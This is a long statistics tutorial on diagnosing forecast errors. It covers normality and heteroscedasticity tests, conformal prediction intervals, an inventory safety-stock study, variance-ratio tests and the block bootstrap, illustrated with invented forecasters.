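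The other two tests compare cumulative distributions. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of errors at or below x, and F(x) the corresponding probability under a normal distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is the largest gap between the two curves. The Anderson-Darling statistic A² averages the squared gap over the whole distribution with a weight of 1/(F(1 − F)). This weight is 4 at the median and 101 at the first percentile, so A² is more sensitive than D to gaps in the tails. In NIST's *Anderson-Darling Test*, 1,000 random numbers from a normal distribution give an A² of 0.26, well below the 5% threshold of 0.752. Random numbers from a double exponential distribution, which is symmetric with heavy tails, give 5.8.

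The standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov table assumes that the analyst knew the mean and variance beforehand. Lilliefors (1967) showed that the table is not valid when the analyst estimates them from the same sample. Estimating them moves the normal curve towards the data, which makes the test statistic D smaller than it would be with the true curve. For 400 errors, the standard 5% threshold is 0.068, while the corrected table in *Lilliefors/Van Soest's test of normality* (Abdi and Molin, 2007) gives 0.045 at 5% and 0.052 at 1%. An analyst who uses the standard table therefore rejects normal errors less than 1% of the time instead of 5%, and misses more real departures from normality.

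Abdi and Molin's worked example wrongly rejects normality for 20 residuals from a memory experiment. They report a D of 0.250, above their threshold of 0.192, but they compare each step of Fₙ with the normal probability at the previous data point, which is an easy mistake to repeat. Comparing the two at the same point gives a D of 0.149, so the test does not reject normality.

D is not very good at detecting non-normal errors, even with the right table. *On the Bahadur slope of the Lilliefors and the Cramér–von Mises tests* reports that the corrected test gave high p-values in simulations, while Anderson-Darling was competitive with Shapiro-Wilk. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) cites comparisons in which Shapiro-Wilk was the most powerful.

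### When the tests disagree

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They also simulated data to test how soon their method would detect an acceleration in AI progress. The simulations used normal noise because the residuals from the real data looked approximately normal. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject normality (p ≈ 0.81), but the Shapiro-Wilk, Anderson-Darling and Jarque-Bera tests all rejected it.

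Ho and colleagues concluded that this was not critical, because they were mainly interested in the trend among frontier models, the most capable at the time of release. They added that assuming normal noise "remains a limitation" and that a more careful analysis would model it.

The lenient table can't fully explain the disagreement. In the standard table, a p-value of 0.81 corresponds to a √n·D of about 0.64. The corrected threshold at the 20% level is about 0.74, so the corrected p-value would still be above 0.2. More likely, the residuals differ from a normal distribution mainly in the tails, where there are too few cases to produce a large D.

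The tails may also affect the frontier trend. A model counts as frontier if its estimated capability is higher than that of every earlier model, so the frontier tends to include models with large positive noise. A few extreme values near the end of the record could then look like an acceleration. Even with normal noise, the method falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that contained none.

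### Heavy tails from unequal variances

Errors can have heavy tails even if each one comes from a normal distribution. A normal error with variance v has an average fourth power of 3v². If v differs between cases, the pooled errors have a variance of E[v] and an average fourth power of 3E[v²], so

K = 3E[v²]/E[v]² − 3 = 3·Var(v)/E[v]².

This is positive whenever the variance is not constant.

Suppose the invented forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 7 on hard days and 4 on easy days. If 3 days in 11 are hard, the overall variance is 25, as in the record. The variance of v is (3/11)(8/11)(49 − 16)² = 216, so K = 3 × 216/625, or about 1.04. Errors of more than 15 points, which is three overall standard deviations, occur on 0.89% of days, whereas a normal distribution would give 0.27%.

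With 400 errors, a K of 1.04 gives a Jarque-Bera statistic of about 18, far above the threshold. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would usually not reject normality, however, because the mixture's cumulative distribution differs from the normal curve by at most 0.019. Ho and colleagues found the same disagreement. Unequal variance is a plausible cause there too, because benchmark scores have less room to vary near 0% and 100%.

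MathWorks' *Residual Diagnostics* suggests considering a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, when standardized residuals have excess kurtosis. This is good advice if the analyst has divided each error by the standard deviation for its own case. For example, errors might be normal with a standard deviation of 7 on hard days and 4 on easy days, and have an overall standard deviation of 5. If the analyst divided every error by 5, the results would have excess kurtosis, and a t distribution with about 10 degrees of freedom would match it. But the resulting intervals would be equally wide every day, too narrow on hard days and too wide on easy ones. Dividing by 7 on hard days and 4 on easy days would give exactly normal errors. So an analyst should check for unequal variance before fitting a heavy-tailed distribution.

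### The effect of sample size

Like the t-test for bias, a normality test can miss large departures in a short record and detect trivial ones in a long one. For errors without skewness, the Jarque-Bera threshold corresponds to an excess kurtosis of 1.9 with 40 errors, 0.6 with 400 and 0.06 with 40,000. The mixture above would often pass the test with 40 errors, yet an excess kurtosis of 0.06 changes the coverage of a normal 95% interval by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Counting separately how many held-out outcomes fall above and below the intervals is a more useful check.

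Strong autocorrelation makes normality tests less reliable. If normal errors follow a first-order autoregression with correlation ρ, the variance of the skewness estimate is multiplied by (1 + ρ³)/(1 − ρ³). This factor is only 1.06 at the invented forecaster's correlation of 0.3, but it is 13 at 0.95, where the usual thresholds would give many false alarms.

An analyst can get test thresholds from a bootstrap, which generates many artificial samples, instead of from standard tables. *Assessing Distributional Properties of Forecast Errors* (Vávra, 2018) did this for macroeconomic forecast errors in the G7 countries and found that symmetry was a reasonable assumption but normality was not. Intervals for such forecasts can extend equally far on both sides, but a normal formula may give the wrong width.

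### Intervals without a normal formula

Some forecasters issue a full probability distribution instead of a single number. The documentation of sktime, a forecasting library, gives the example of a normal distribution with mean 42 and variance 1. The probability integral transform checks such forecasts by computing

u = F(y),

the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred. If the outcome is 43 in this example, u is 0.84. When the forecast distributions are right and continuous, u falls below any level p with probability p, so a histogram of many u values should be flat. It is U-shaped if the distributions are too narrow and has a hump in the middle if they are too wide. A pile of values near 1 means that the forecasts are too low.

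No particular shape is necessary, since F can be any distribution and can change from case to case. But a forecaster that issued the long-run distribution of outcomes every day would pass this check without being informative, like a constant forecast of the mean.

Quantile forecasts describe only part of the distribution. One model trained with pinball loss at α = 0.025 and another at α = 0.975 give a 95% interval that can be lopsided and widen on days that are harder to forecast. The analyst still has to check on held-out data that about 2.5% of outcomes fall below the lower forecast and about 2.5% above the upper one.

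For a model that gives only point forecasts, the textbook section *Prediction intervals* suggests adding randomly drawn past errors to the forecast. It says this assumes only that the errors are uncorrelated, but drawing from a single pool also assumes that the errors have the same distribution in every case.

Conformal prediction also uses past errors, but it comes with a guarantee. The basic version has four steps:

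1. Fit the model on the training data.
2. Compute the absolute errors on n calibration cases that were not used for fitting.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest of these, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. Use the interval f ± q for each new forecast.

With 400 calibration days and α = 0.05, q is the 381st smallest absolute error. If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new absolute error is equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks. The probability that it is no larger than q is therefore at least 381/401, or 95%. This doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, though a bad model will have wide intervals.

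Exchangeability fails when errors drift, and it is doubtful in any extrapolation. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses conformal intervals for scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a language model's loss from quantities such as its size and amount of training data. It uses calibration cases that lie along the axis of extrapolation so that their errors resemble those of the new predictions.

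In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested conformal and least-squares intervals on synthetic data at larger scales than those used for fitting. Conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 89.7% of the results, while least-squares intervals with a 95% target covered only 61.3%. Non-normal errors may not explain the least-squares shortfall, because a formula with the wrong shape can also miss badly when extrapolated.

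### Average coverage and coverage within groups

The conformal guarantee covers only the average over all cases. For the mixture of hard and easy days, q would be about 10 points. The interval f ± 10 would contain the outcome on 95% of all days, but only 85% of hard days and almost 99% of easy ones. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem for boxes drawn around objects in images. A single margin for every box was wider than necessary for easy objects and could be too narrow for hard ones.

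Scaled conformal prediction divides each calibration error by an estimate of the typical error size for that case, finds q from these ratios, and multiplies q by the estimate for each new case. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) notes that this keeps the average coverage guarantee while adjusting interval width to the uncertainty. With perfect estimates for the invented forecaster, the intervals would be ±13.7 on hard days and ±7.8 on easy ones, with 95% coverage on both. They would be slightly narrower on average, at ±9.4. With poor estimates, the average guarantee would still hold, but coverage could again differ between hard and easy days.

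The analyst can guarantee coverage within known groups by calibrating each group separately. With the basic method, each group needs at least 19 calibration cases to get a finite 95% interval. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous input unless its intervals are uselessly wide.

The groups must depend only on information available at forecast time. If the invented forecaster were calibrated, with normal errors and a constant standard deviation of 5, its 95% intervals would be correct for every forecast but would contain only about 92% of the highest tenth of outcomes. This is because selecting high outcomes also selects large positive errors.

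## Does the size of errors change across the range?

Errors are heteroscedastic when their variance differs between cases, and homoscedastic when it is constant. To find out whether error variance changes across the range, an analyst should rank the days by the forecast, or by something else known in advance, rather than by the outcome, which includes the error. The invented forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 7 on the 40 days with the lowest scores and 4 on the 40 days with the highest. Those days were ranked by outcome, so the difference does not establish that the errors are heteroscedastic.

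Ranking errors by outcome can make their variance seem to change sharply across the range when it is constant. Suppose a forecaster predicts either 40 or 60, equally often, and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5 for both forecasts. On days with an outcome of 50, half the errors are +10 and half are −10, so their standard deviation is 10. On days with an outcome of 30, nearly every error is −10, because such a low outcome almost always follows a forecast of 40. The errors therefore seem to vary a lot in the middle of the range and hardly at all at the ends.

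### Bins and ranks

Consider a second invented forecaster, which predicts how many thousand parcels a depot will handle each day. The record covers 400 held-out days. The forecasts average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors average zero at every forecast level, with an overall standard deviation of 5. Sorting the days into fifths by forecast gives:

| Days, ranked by forecast | Average forecast | Standard deviation of errors |
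|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 29 | 4.1 |
| Second | 42 | 4.7 |
| Third | 50 | 5.0 |
| Fourth | 58 | 5.3 |
| Highest fifth | 71 | 5.8 |

For normal errors, a standard deviation s estimated from n cases has a standard error of about s/√(2n), which is 0.3 to 0.5 here. Chance could therefore explain the differences between neighbouring bins, but it is a less likely explanation for the steady rise from 4.1 to 5.8.

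A rank correlation avoids the choice of bins. The analyst ranks the days by forecast and again by absolute error, then correlates the two sets of ranks. If the size of the error is unrelated to the forecast, the correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n, or 0.05 for the depot. The depot's correlation would be about 0.13, which is significant. A few very large errors can't dominate a rank correlation, but the test can miss a variance that is high at both ends of the range and low in the middle.

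### One auxiliary regression, step by step

The best-known test comes from Pagan and Breusch (1979), in *A Simple Test for Heteroscedasticity and Random Coefficient Variation*. It uses an auxiliary regression, a second regression that tries to explain the squared errors. Koenker's 1981 version is the easiest to compute:

1. Remove any bias from the errors, including bias that varies with the forecast.
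2. Square each error. A forecast of 30 followed by an outcome of 33 gives 9, and a forecast of 70 followed by 62 gives 64.
3. Regress the squared errors on the forecasts. Suppose the fitted line for the depot is 5 + 0.4f.
4. Multiply the R² of this regression by the number of cases. Here R² is 0.0265, so the statistic is 400 × 0.0265 = 10.6.
5. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each explanatory variable. With one variable, the 5% threshold is 3.84.

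The depot's statistic has a p-value of about 0.001, so the test rejects constant variance. The fitted variance nearly triples, from 13 at a forecast of 20 to 37 at a forecast of 80. R² is low despite this increase because one squared error is a very noisy measure of variance. If an error is normal with variance v, its square averages v and has a standard deviation of 1.4v, so even the correct line explains little of the variation.

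Breusch and Pagan's original statistic divides the explained sum of squares by 2s⁴, where s² is the overall error variance, which gives 11.5 for the depot. Berenguer-Rico and Wilms note Koenker's finding that this test has the correct false-alarm rate only if the errors are normal. In large samples the original statistic equals Koenker's times 1 + K/2, where K is the excess kurtosis of the errors. For double exponential errors with constant variance, K is 3 and the original test gives a false alarm more than 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. According to R Documentation's *Breusch-Pagan Test*, a standard function in the R language uses Koenker's version by default, so a published "Breusch-Pagan" result may come from either version.

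The test also works for forecasters other than linear regressions. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) runs the robust form on the errors of machine-learning models that predict critical heat flux, the point at which boiling stops cooling a surface effectively. Its auxiliary regression uses the models' input features, instead of the forecast, as explanatory variables. The explanatory variable can also be the previous squared error, which tests whether large errors tend to follow large errors.

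### White's test and the Goldfeld-Quandt test

A straight line cannot detect a variance that is equally high at both ends of the range. White's test adds the squares and products of the explanatory variables to the auxiliary regression and again uses n times R². With the forecast f alone, the regression has two variables, f and f², and the threshold is 5.99. With ten inputs, it has 65 variables and the threshold is about 85, so the test may miss a variance that depends on only one input.

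The Goldfeld-Quandt test orders the cases, leaves out the middle ones and divides the error variance at one end by the variance at the other. For the depot's highest and lowest fifths, the ratio is 5.8²/4.1², or 2.0. With 80 normal errors in each group, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equal variance when this ratio is above about 1.56. Heavy-tailed errors also cause false alarms in this test.

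No test is best at detecting every pattern of unequal variance. Feng and Song (2026), in *Robust Tests for Heteroskedasticity in Nonparametric Regression under Covariate-Dependent Higher-Order Moments*, compared tests on simulated samples of 200 cases. When the variance rose sevenfold in a straight line across the range, one of their new tests detected it 95% of the time, compared with 87% for an older test by Zheng. When the variance was high at both ends and low in the middle, the new test detected it only 69% of the time, compared with 99% for Zheng's. The new test adds up differences in variance from one end of the range to the other, so high and low stretches partly cancel.

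The thresholds are approximations for large samples. In *Simulation-based finite-sample tests for heteroskedasticity and ARCH effects*, Dufour, Khalaf and colleagues (2004) review earlier studies in which the real false-alarm rate was often far above or below the intended one. They propose simulating many records with constant variance and a chosen error distribution, computing the statistic for each, and counting how often it is at least as large as the observed one.

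### A curve that looks like changing variance

The auxiliary regression explains squared errors, which contain bias as well as variance:

E[e² | f] = Var(e | f) + (E[e | f])².

Suppose another forecaster for the depot has errors with a constant variance of 16, but its bias varies with the forecast. On average, its forecasts are 9 too low at 20 and 80, right at 35 and 65, and 3 too high at 50. If the average error follows a parabola through these points and the forecasts are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 15, the mean error over all days is zero and the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 1, so the forecaster passes both checks for bias. But its mean squared error is 97 at forecasts of 20 and 80, 16 at 35 and 65, and 25 at 50. White's test would show strong heteroscedasticity, and an analyst might respond by widening the error bars when the forecasts themselves need correcting.

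This is why the analyst first has to remove bias that varies with the forecast. The analyst can regress the errors on f and f², or fit a more flexible curve, and square only what is left. Subtracting the mean error within each bin helps less if the mean changes inside the bin. If the mean rises evenly from 0 to 12 across a bin, the rise adds 12²/12 = 12 to that bin's variance. Feng and Song give the same warning about the variances they calculated within four ranges of height in a study of earnings.

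That study also found a case where a missing input may explain unequal variance. Feng and Song tested whether the spread of weekly earnings, on a log scale, depended on height among 6,649 British employees aged 33. They rejected constant variance for the whole sample (p = 0.0002), but not for men (p = 0.59) or women (p = 0.54) separately. If a share q of the people at a given height are men, and men's average log earnings there differ from women's by d, the difference adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance. This amount changes with height because the share of men does. Feng and Song caution that the results don't prove that variance is constant within each sex, or that mixing the sexes is the only cause of the unequal variance. Adding a missing input like this to a forecaster would reduce its errors and make their variance more even.

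### What unequal variance changes

Heteroscedasticity doesn't bias a forecast of the conditional mean, as the example of Gneiting's statistician showed, so the depot's forecasts need no correction.

The errors grow with the forecast, so a single 95% interval of ±9.8 is too wide at low forecasts and too narrow at high ones. If the errors are normal, it contains 99% of outcomes at a forecast of 20 but only 89% at a forecast of 80, when running out of staff or vans probably costs the most.

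Unequal variance also makes least-squares training inefficient. *Testing Heteroskedasticity Under Measurement Error* (2026) quotes the economist Halbert White's summary of the problem for linear models: "consistent but inefficient parameter estimates and inconsistent covariance matrix estimates". This means the coefficients approach their true values as the data grow, but more slowly than they could, and the usual standard errors may be wrong however much data there is. Suppose a model must learn one constant from n cases, half with an error variance of 13 and half with 37. The plain average has a variance of 25/n. Weighting each case by the inverse of its variance lowers this to 19.2/n, a reduction that would take about 30% more data with the plain average.

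The wrong standard errors matter for some of the earlier diagnostics, such as the test of the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope. White (1980), in *A Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator and a Direct Test for Heteroskedasticity*, gave a correction that needs no model of how the variance changes. For the slope of a regression on f, with residuals u, it estimates the variance as

Σ (f − f̄)²u² / [Σ (f − f̄)²]².

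Robust standard errors of this kind became the most common response to heteroscedasticity in economics. In a survey reported by Dufour and colleagues, they appeared in 30% of the 379 papers from 1980 to 1997. They correct tests on the coefficients but don't change the forecasts or their error bars.

### An inventory study with 153 products

Companies keep safety stock, which is extra inventory for weeks when demand exceeds the forecast. The standard formula multiplies the standard deviation of weekly forecast errors by the square root of the lead time, which assumes that errors are independent and have constant variance. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) checked these assumptions on a consumer goods company's weekly forecasts from 2021 to 2024.

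The study kept 153 of the company's 218 products, covering 96% of production volume. It dropped 21 products with too little history, 23 with forecasts that were far too high on average, and 21 that would have needed more than a month's sales as safety stock. The results therefore leave out some of the products with the worst errors.

| Check | Products affected | Corrected for multiple testing |
|---|---|---|
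| Durbin-Watson below 1.5 | 50.3% | Not a formal test |
| Ljung-Box, lags 1 to 4 | 58.2% | Yes |
| Shapiro-Wilk test of normality | 30.7% | Not stated |
| Breusch-Pagan, variance against forecast | 47.1% | Apparently not |
| Koenker-Bassett, variance against forecast | 43.1% | Yes |

Among the products with a Durbin-Watson statistic below 1.5, lag-one autocorrelation averaged 0.35. The Koenker-Bassett test is a variant of Breusch-Pagan that doesn't assume normally distributed errors.

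The correction matters because the study ran each test 153 times. If every product had constant variance, a test at the 5% level would still reject it for about eight products, and at least one false alarm would be almost certain. The study used Holm's method, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/153, the next with 0.05/152, and so on, and stops rejecting at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Koenker-Bassett test rejected constant variance for 66 products after this correction, so the 66th smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/88, or 0.00057. With one explanatory variable, this requires a test statistic of about 12, compared with 3.84 without the correction.

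The significant Breusch-Pagan statistics range from about 4 to 55. Since some are far below 12, the 47.1% is almost certainly uncorrected and isn't directly comparable with the 43.1%.

Overlapping data weaken both figures. The variance tests used errors added up over four weeks, and each total shared three weeks with the next. If the variance is constant, weekly errors are independent and normal, and the forecast changes slowly, this overlap makes the statistic about 2.75 times too large on average. The uncorrected test would then flag about 24% of products with constant variance, or up to 36 of the 153. At a threshold of 12, the rate would be about 4%, or up to 6 products. Autocorrelation in the weekly errors would raise these rates further, but 66 rejections are still good evidence that error variance depends on the forecast for many products. Bias may explain some of this dependence, since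 the forecasts tended to be too high and the amount may have varied with sales volume.

Multiple testing is also a problem with a single product if the analyst tries the forecast, the season and every input as the explanatory variable and reports the smallest p-value. Dufour and colleagues study a similar case where the variance changes at an unknown date and the analyst tests every possible date. They simulate how small the smallest p-value would be by chance and use that as the threshold.

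### Transforming, weighting and predicting the variance

One remedy is to train the model on a transformed outcome. Taking logarithms evens out the errors when their standard deviation is proportional to the level of the outcome, and taking square roots does so when their variance is proportional to it. The depot's error variance is roughly proportional to the forecast, so square roots make the standard deviation nearly constant, at about 0.40 for a forecast of 20 and 0.34 for a forecast of 80. Logarithms would overcorrect, giving 0.18 and 0.08. As with the workers' compensation claims, forecasts converted back to the original scale then need a correction to recover the mean. If errors on the log scale are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correction is 4.6% upward.

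Weighted least squares keeps the original scale and the original target. It minimises

Σ (y − f)² / v,

where v is an estimate of the error variance for each case, so noisy cases count for less. The weights must depend only on information known in advance. Dividing by the squared outcome, for example, gives low outcomes more weight and makes the forecasts too low on average.

Weighting improves the fit but doesn't by itself supply error bars, which need a prediction of the variance. The simplest method is to use the fitted line from the auxiliary regression. For the depot, this gives intervals of f ± 1.96√(5 + 0.4f), or about ±7 at a forecast of 20 and ±12 at 80. A neural network can instead output a forecast f and a variance v together, and train on the loss

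½ ln v + (y − f)² / (2v).

For a given forecast, the average loss is lowest when v equals the expected squared error. That error includes squared bias, so the network can raise v where its forecasts are wrong instead of correcting them. Raising v also gives those cases less weight in training, which slows the correction. A useful check is to divide each held-out error by √v and run the bias and variance tests on the results.

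The inventory study fitted a straight line with non-negative coefficients to each product's squared errors and used it to scale the safety stock. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues acknowledge that this mixes variance with conditional bias. In a simulation of 2025, their full method cut average inventory by 9.9% compared with the company's own method and raised the share of requested units delivered from 96.7% to 97.4%. But the full method also changed the error distributions and the service target. Removing only the variance scaling made no significant difference to average inventory (p = 0.50) or to the share delivered (p = 0.45).

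The scaling seemed to improve deliveries more for products with larger Breusch-Pagan statistics (p = 0.044), but this result would not remain significant after Holm's correction across the study's five reported analyses of the scaling. A joint test of inventory and deliveries gave much stronger evidence that the effect of scaling varied with the Breusch-Pagan statistic (p = 0.000002).

Predicting the size of errors also takes a lot of data. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict the ratings that people give to texts. They found strong heteroscedasticity, so they chose methods whose intervals vary in width and aimed for 90% coverage. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and 800 calibration cases, conformalized quantile regression, which adjusts quantile forecasts using past errors, covered 91% to 94% of the ratings, and a histogram-based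 method covered 83% to 89%. On four smaller datasets with about 100 calibration cases each, the histogram-based method covered only 69% to 79%. Conformalized quantile regression still covered at least 95%, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, so they ruled out little of the scale.

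## Why errors may vary more in one tail than in the other

The depot's errors vary more at high forecasts, while the first invented forecaster's errors seem to vary more at low scores. Error-variance asymmetry is this kind of difference between the lower and upper tails. Noisy outcomes, scarce training data, the limits of a scale or poor measurements can cause it, but it can also appear when the errors have the same variance at every forecast.

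Unequal error variance is easy to confuse with skewness, which concerns the shape of the errors among similar cases. Suppose a forecaster's error is −1 with probability 0.8 and +4 with probability 0.2, whatever the forecast. These errors average zero and are strongly skewed, but their variance is always 4. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 7 at low forecasts and 4 at high ones have unequal variance, but are symmetric at every forecast.

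Unequal costs are a different matter again, because they belong to the decision that depends on the forecast. van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations*, keep the two apart by defining several asymmetric losses and then deriving an error distribution to match each one. One of them is the linex loss,

exp(τe) − τe − 1.

With τ = 1, the linex loss is 4.4 for a forecast that is 2 too low and 1.1 for one that is 2 too high. If the outcomes are normal with variance v given the available information, the forecast with the lowest expected linex loss is the mean plus τv/2. With τ = 0.1, this adds about 2.5 points where the variance is 49 and 0.8 where it is 16. If the variance differed between the two tails, a forecaster trained with this loss would therefore have different mean errors in them, even if it had no fault.

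### Bias and variance within each tail

Within a tail, as over the whole record, the mean squared error is the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors. For the invented forecaster, with the tails ranked by outcome:

| Tail | Mean error | Squared bias | Error variance | Mean squared error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | −2.6 | 6.8 | 49 | 55.8 | 7.5 |
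| Highest tenth | +3.4 | 11.6 | 16 | 27.6 | 5.2 |

The root mean squared errors, 7.5 in the lowest tenth and 5.2 in the highest, understate the difference in spread between the tails. The variance ratio is 49/16, or about 3.1, but squared bias makes up 42% of the mean squared error in the highest tenth and only 12% in the lowest. In other records, bias could hide the difference in spread completely. For example, a tail with a mean error of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has the same root mean squared error, 5.1, as a tail with a mean error of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, even though the first needs a correction to its forecasts and the second needs wider error bars.

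### Testing the variance ratio

The classical F-test, like the Goldfeld-Quandt test, uses the ratio of two variances. With 40 independent normal errors in each tail, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equal variances when the larger variance is more than about 1.9 times the smaller. The recorded ratio of 3.1 is far above this threshold, with a p-value below 0.001.

This p-value relies heavily on the errors being normal. In large samples, the logarithm of the variance ratio has a standard error of about

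√((2 + K₁)/n₁ + (2 + K₂)/n₂),

where K₁ and K₂ are the excess kurtoses in the two tails. For normal errors this is 0.32, and the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 1.6 to 5.7. If both tails have an excess kurtosis of 3, the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.2. A larger sample doesn't help, because the F-test leaves K out at every sample size. Gastwirth, Gel and Miao (2010), in *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances*, recount George Box's 1953 finding about Bartlett's test, which extends the comparison to several groups. Box thought it more useful for detecting non-normal data than for detecting unequal variances.

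The F-test can also miss a real difference. Gastwirth and colleagues describe a study of Philippine pottery that compared the circumferences of 55 pots from one community with those of 170 from another. The variance ratio of 1.24 was not significant under the F-test, but a robust test gave a p-value of 0.001.

That robust test was the Brown-Forsythe version of Levene's test. It replaces each error with its distance from the median error in its tail,

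z = |e − median|,

and then compares the average z in the two tails with an ordinary t-test (or, equivalently, an F-test on the averages). A few extreme errors have less influence on these distances than on squared errors. If the invented forecaster's errors are roughly normal within each tail, the average distances are about 5.6 and 3.2, which gives t = 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.003. With ten or fewer cases in a tail the test rejects too rarely, partly because the median error itself always contributes a distance of zero when the number of cases is odd.

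Gastwirth and colleagues recommend tests of this type, but Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues (2022), in *The robusTest package*, point out that the Brown-Forsythe test compares average distances from the median, not variances. They simulated one group from a normal distribution and another from an exponential distribution with the same variance. At a nominal 5% level, the F-test wrongly rejected equal variances about 15% of the time. The Brown-Forsythe test did so 8% of the time with 60 cases in total and 20% with 300. Its error rate rises with sample size because the average distance from the median does differ between the groups, at 0.80 for the normal group and 0.69 for the exponential one.

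Their remedy is to square each error's deviation from its group mean and compare the two groups' averages with Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the squares are equally variable in both groups. This test rejected between 5% and 6% of the time at every sample size they tried. The Brown-Forsythe test is reasonable when the errors have a similar shape in both tails, but the test on squared deviations is safer when one tail is much more skewed than the other.

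Both tests leave out the middle of the record. Gastwirth and colleagues suggest using more groups and testing for a trend by regressing the distances z on the group number. They reanalyzed a study in which 40 people took eyesight tests at three levels of blur. The ordinary Brown-Forsythe test for unequal variability gave a p-value of 0.0012, and the trend version gave 0.0002. For a daily forecaster, the forecasts could be split into ten equal groups.

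### Resampling blocks of days

All of these tests assume independent errors. If the invented forecaster's errors are normal, their autocorrelation of 0.3 gives successive squared errors a correlation of only 0.3², or 0.09, so assuming independence does little harm. It does much more harm when large errors cluster in time. For example, ten of the 40 low-score days might fall in a single bad fortnight, and they would then be worth closer to one independent observation than to ten.

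The block bootstrap allows for such spells by resampling runs of successive days. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) uses it to compare the accuracy of electricity demand forecasts, and the same procedure works for a variance ratio:

1. Keep the 400 days in their original order, each with its forecast and its error.
2. Draw blocks of ℓ successive days at random, with replacement, and join them until there are at least 400 days. Keep the first 400.
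3. Pick out the two tails of this artificial record and compute the ratio of their error variances.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the ratios is an approximate confidence interval.

Resampling the whole record is important because the 40 days in a tail are mostly not consecutive. Single-day blocks would destroy the dependence between days and usually make the interval too narrow. One theoretical rule sets ℓ to the fourth root of the number of observations, which gives four days here. The researchers used blocks of 24 observations and 3,000 resamples in their own comparison. Varga and Zempléni (2016), in *Generalised block bootstrap and its use in meteorology*, fit a time-series model to temperature data and choose the block size from that model. An ordinary block bootstrap draws the first and last days of the record less often because fewer blocks contain them. The stationary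 bootstrap, which draws blocks of random length, avoids this.

Comparing squared deviations amounts to comparing averages, so the analyst can also use methods for the means of autocorrelated series. *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025) develops versions of the two-sample t-test and Welch's test for such series, along with a bootstrap that doesn't need blocks.

### A difference that comes from the sorting

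A significant result means the errors on low-score days probably vary more than those on high-score days. This can be true even if the forecaster's errors have the same variance at every forecast.

Suppose a forecaster's forecasts f follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, so most are small, a few are large, and none is below zero. The outcome is y = f + e, where the errors e are normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and are independent of the forecasts. The forecaster is therefore unbiased at every forecast, and its errors are homoscedastic.

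Now take only the cases with a particular outcome y. Among them, the density of f is proportional to the density of the forecast times the density of the error that would turn it into y:

exp(−f/2) · exp(−(y − f)²/2), for f ≥ 0.

Completing the square in the exponent gives

−(f − (y − ½))²/2, plus terms that don't contain f.

So f follows a normal distribution with mean y − ½ and variance 1, except that the part below zero is missing. Since e = y − f, the error follows a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1, except that the part above y is missing.

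For an outcome of 8, the missing part lies more than seven standard deviations above the mean, so it makes no difference. The errors average 0.5 and have a variance of 1. For an outcome of 0, only the errors below zero are left, about 31% of the distribution. The variance of what remains is

1 + aλ − λ²,

where a = ½ is the distance from the mean to the cut-off and λ is the standard normal density at a divided by the probability above a. Here λ = 0.352/0.309 = 1.141, and the variance is 1 + 0.571 − 1.302 = 0.27. The ratio between the two outcomes is therefore 1/0.27, or about 3.7.

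An outcome of 8 can follow a forecast of 6, 7, 8 or 9, so the error can be positive or negative. An outcome of 0 can only follow a forecast of 0 or more, and a forecast far above 0 would require an improbably large error, so the errors lie in a narrow band. Whole tails differ in the same way, with an error variance of 0.34 in the lowest tenth of outcomes and 1.00 in the highest tenth, a ratio of 2.9. With 40 cases in each tail, an F-test would usually reject equal variances. If the forecasts had their long tail at the low end instead, the low outcomes would have the larger error variance, as they do for the invented forecaster.

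Tweedie's formula describes the effect for any distribution of forecasts, as long as the errors are normal with a constant variance v. Geneticists use it to correct the exaggerated effects of gene variants that they selected for their large estimates, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* explains. Let p(y) be the density of the outcomes. In terms of forecast errors, the formula and its derivative give

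E[e | y] = −v · (ln p)′(y),

Var(e | y) = v + v² · (ln p)″(y).

The second line links the error variance at each outcome to the curvature of the log density there. Far out in an exponential tail, ln p is a straight line and the variance is v. The variance is smaller than v where ln p bends downwards and larger where it bends upwards, as in a valley between two peaks. This is why the forecaster that only predicted 40 or 60 had such variable errors at outcomes of 50. When outcomes are normally distributed, the curvature is the same everywhere, and Lerch and colleagues give the error variance as R² · v at every outcome. Sorting by outcome then shrinks the variance equally in both tails.

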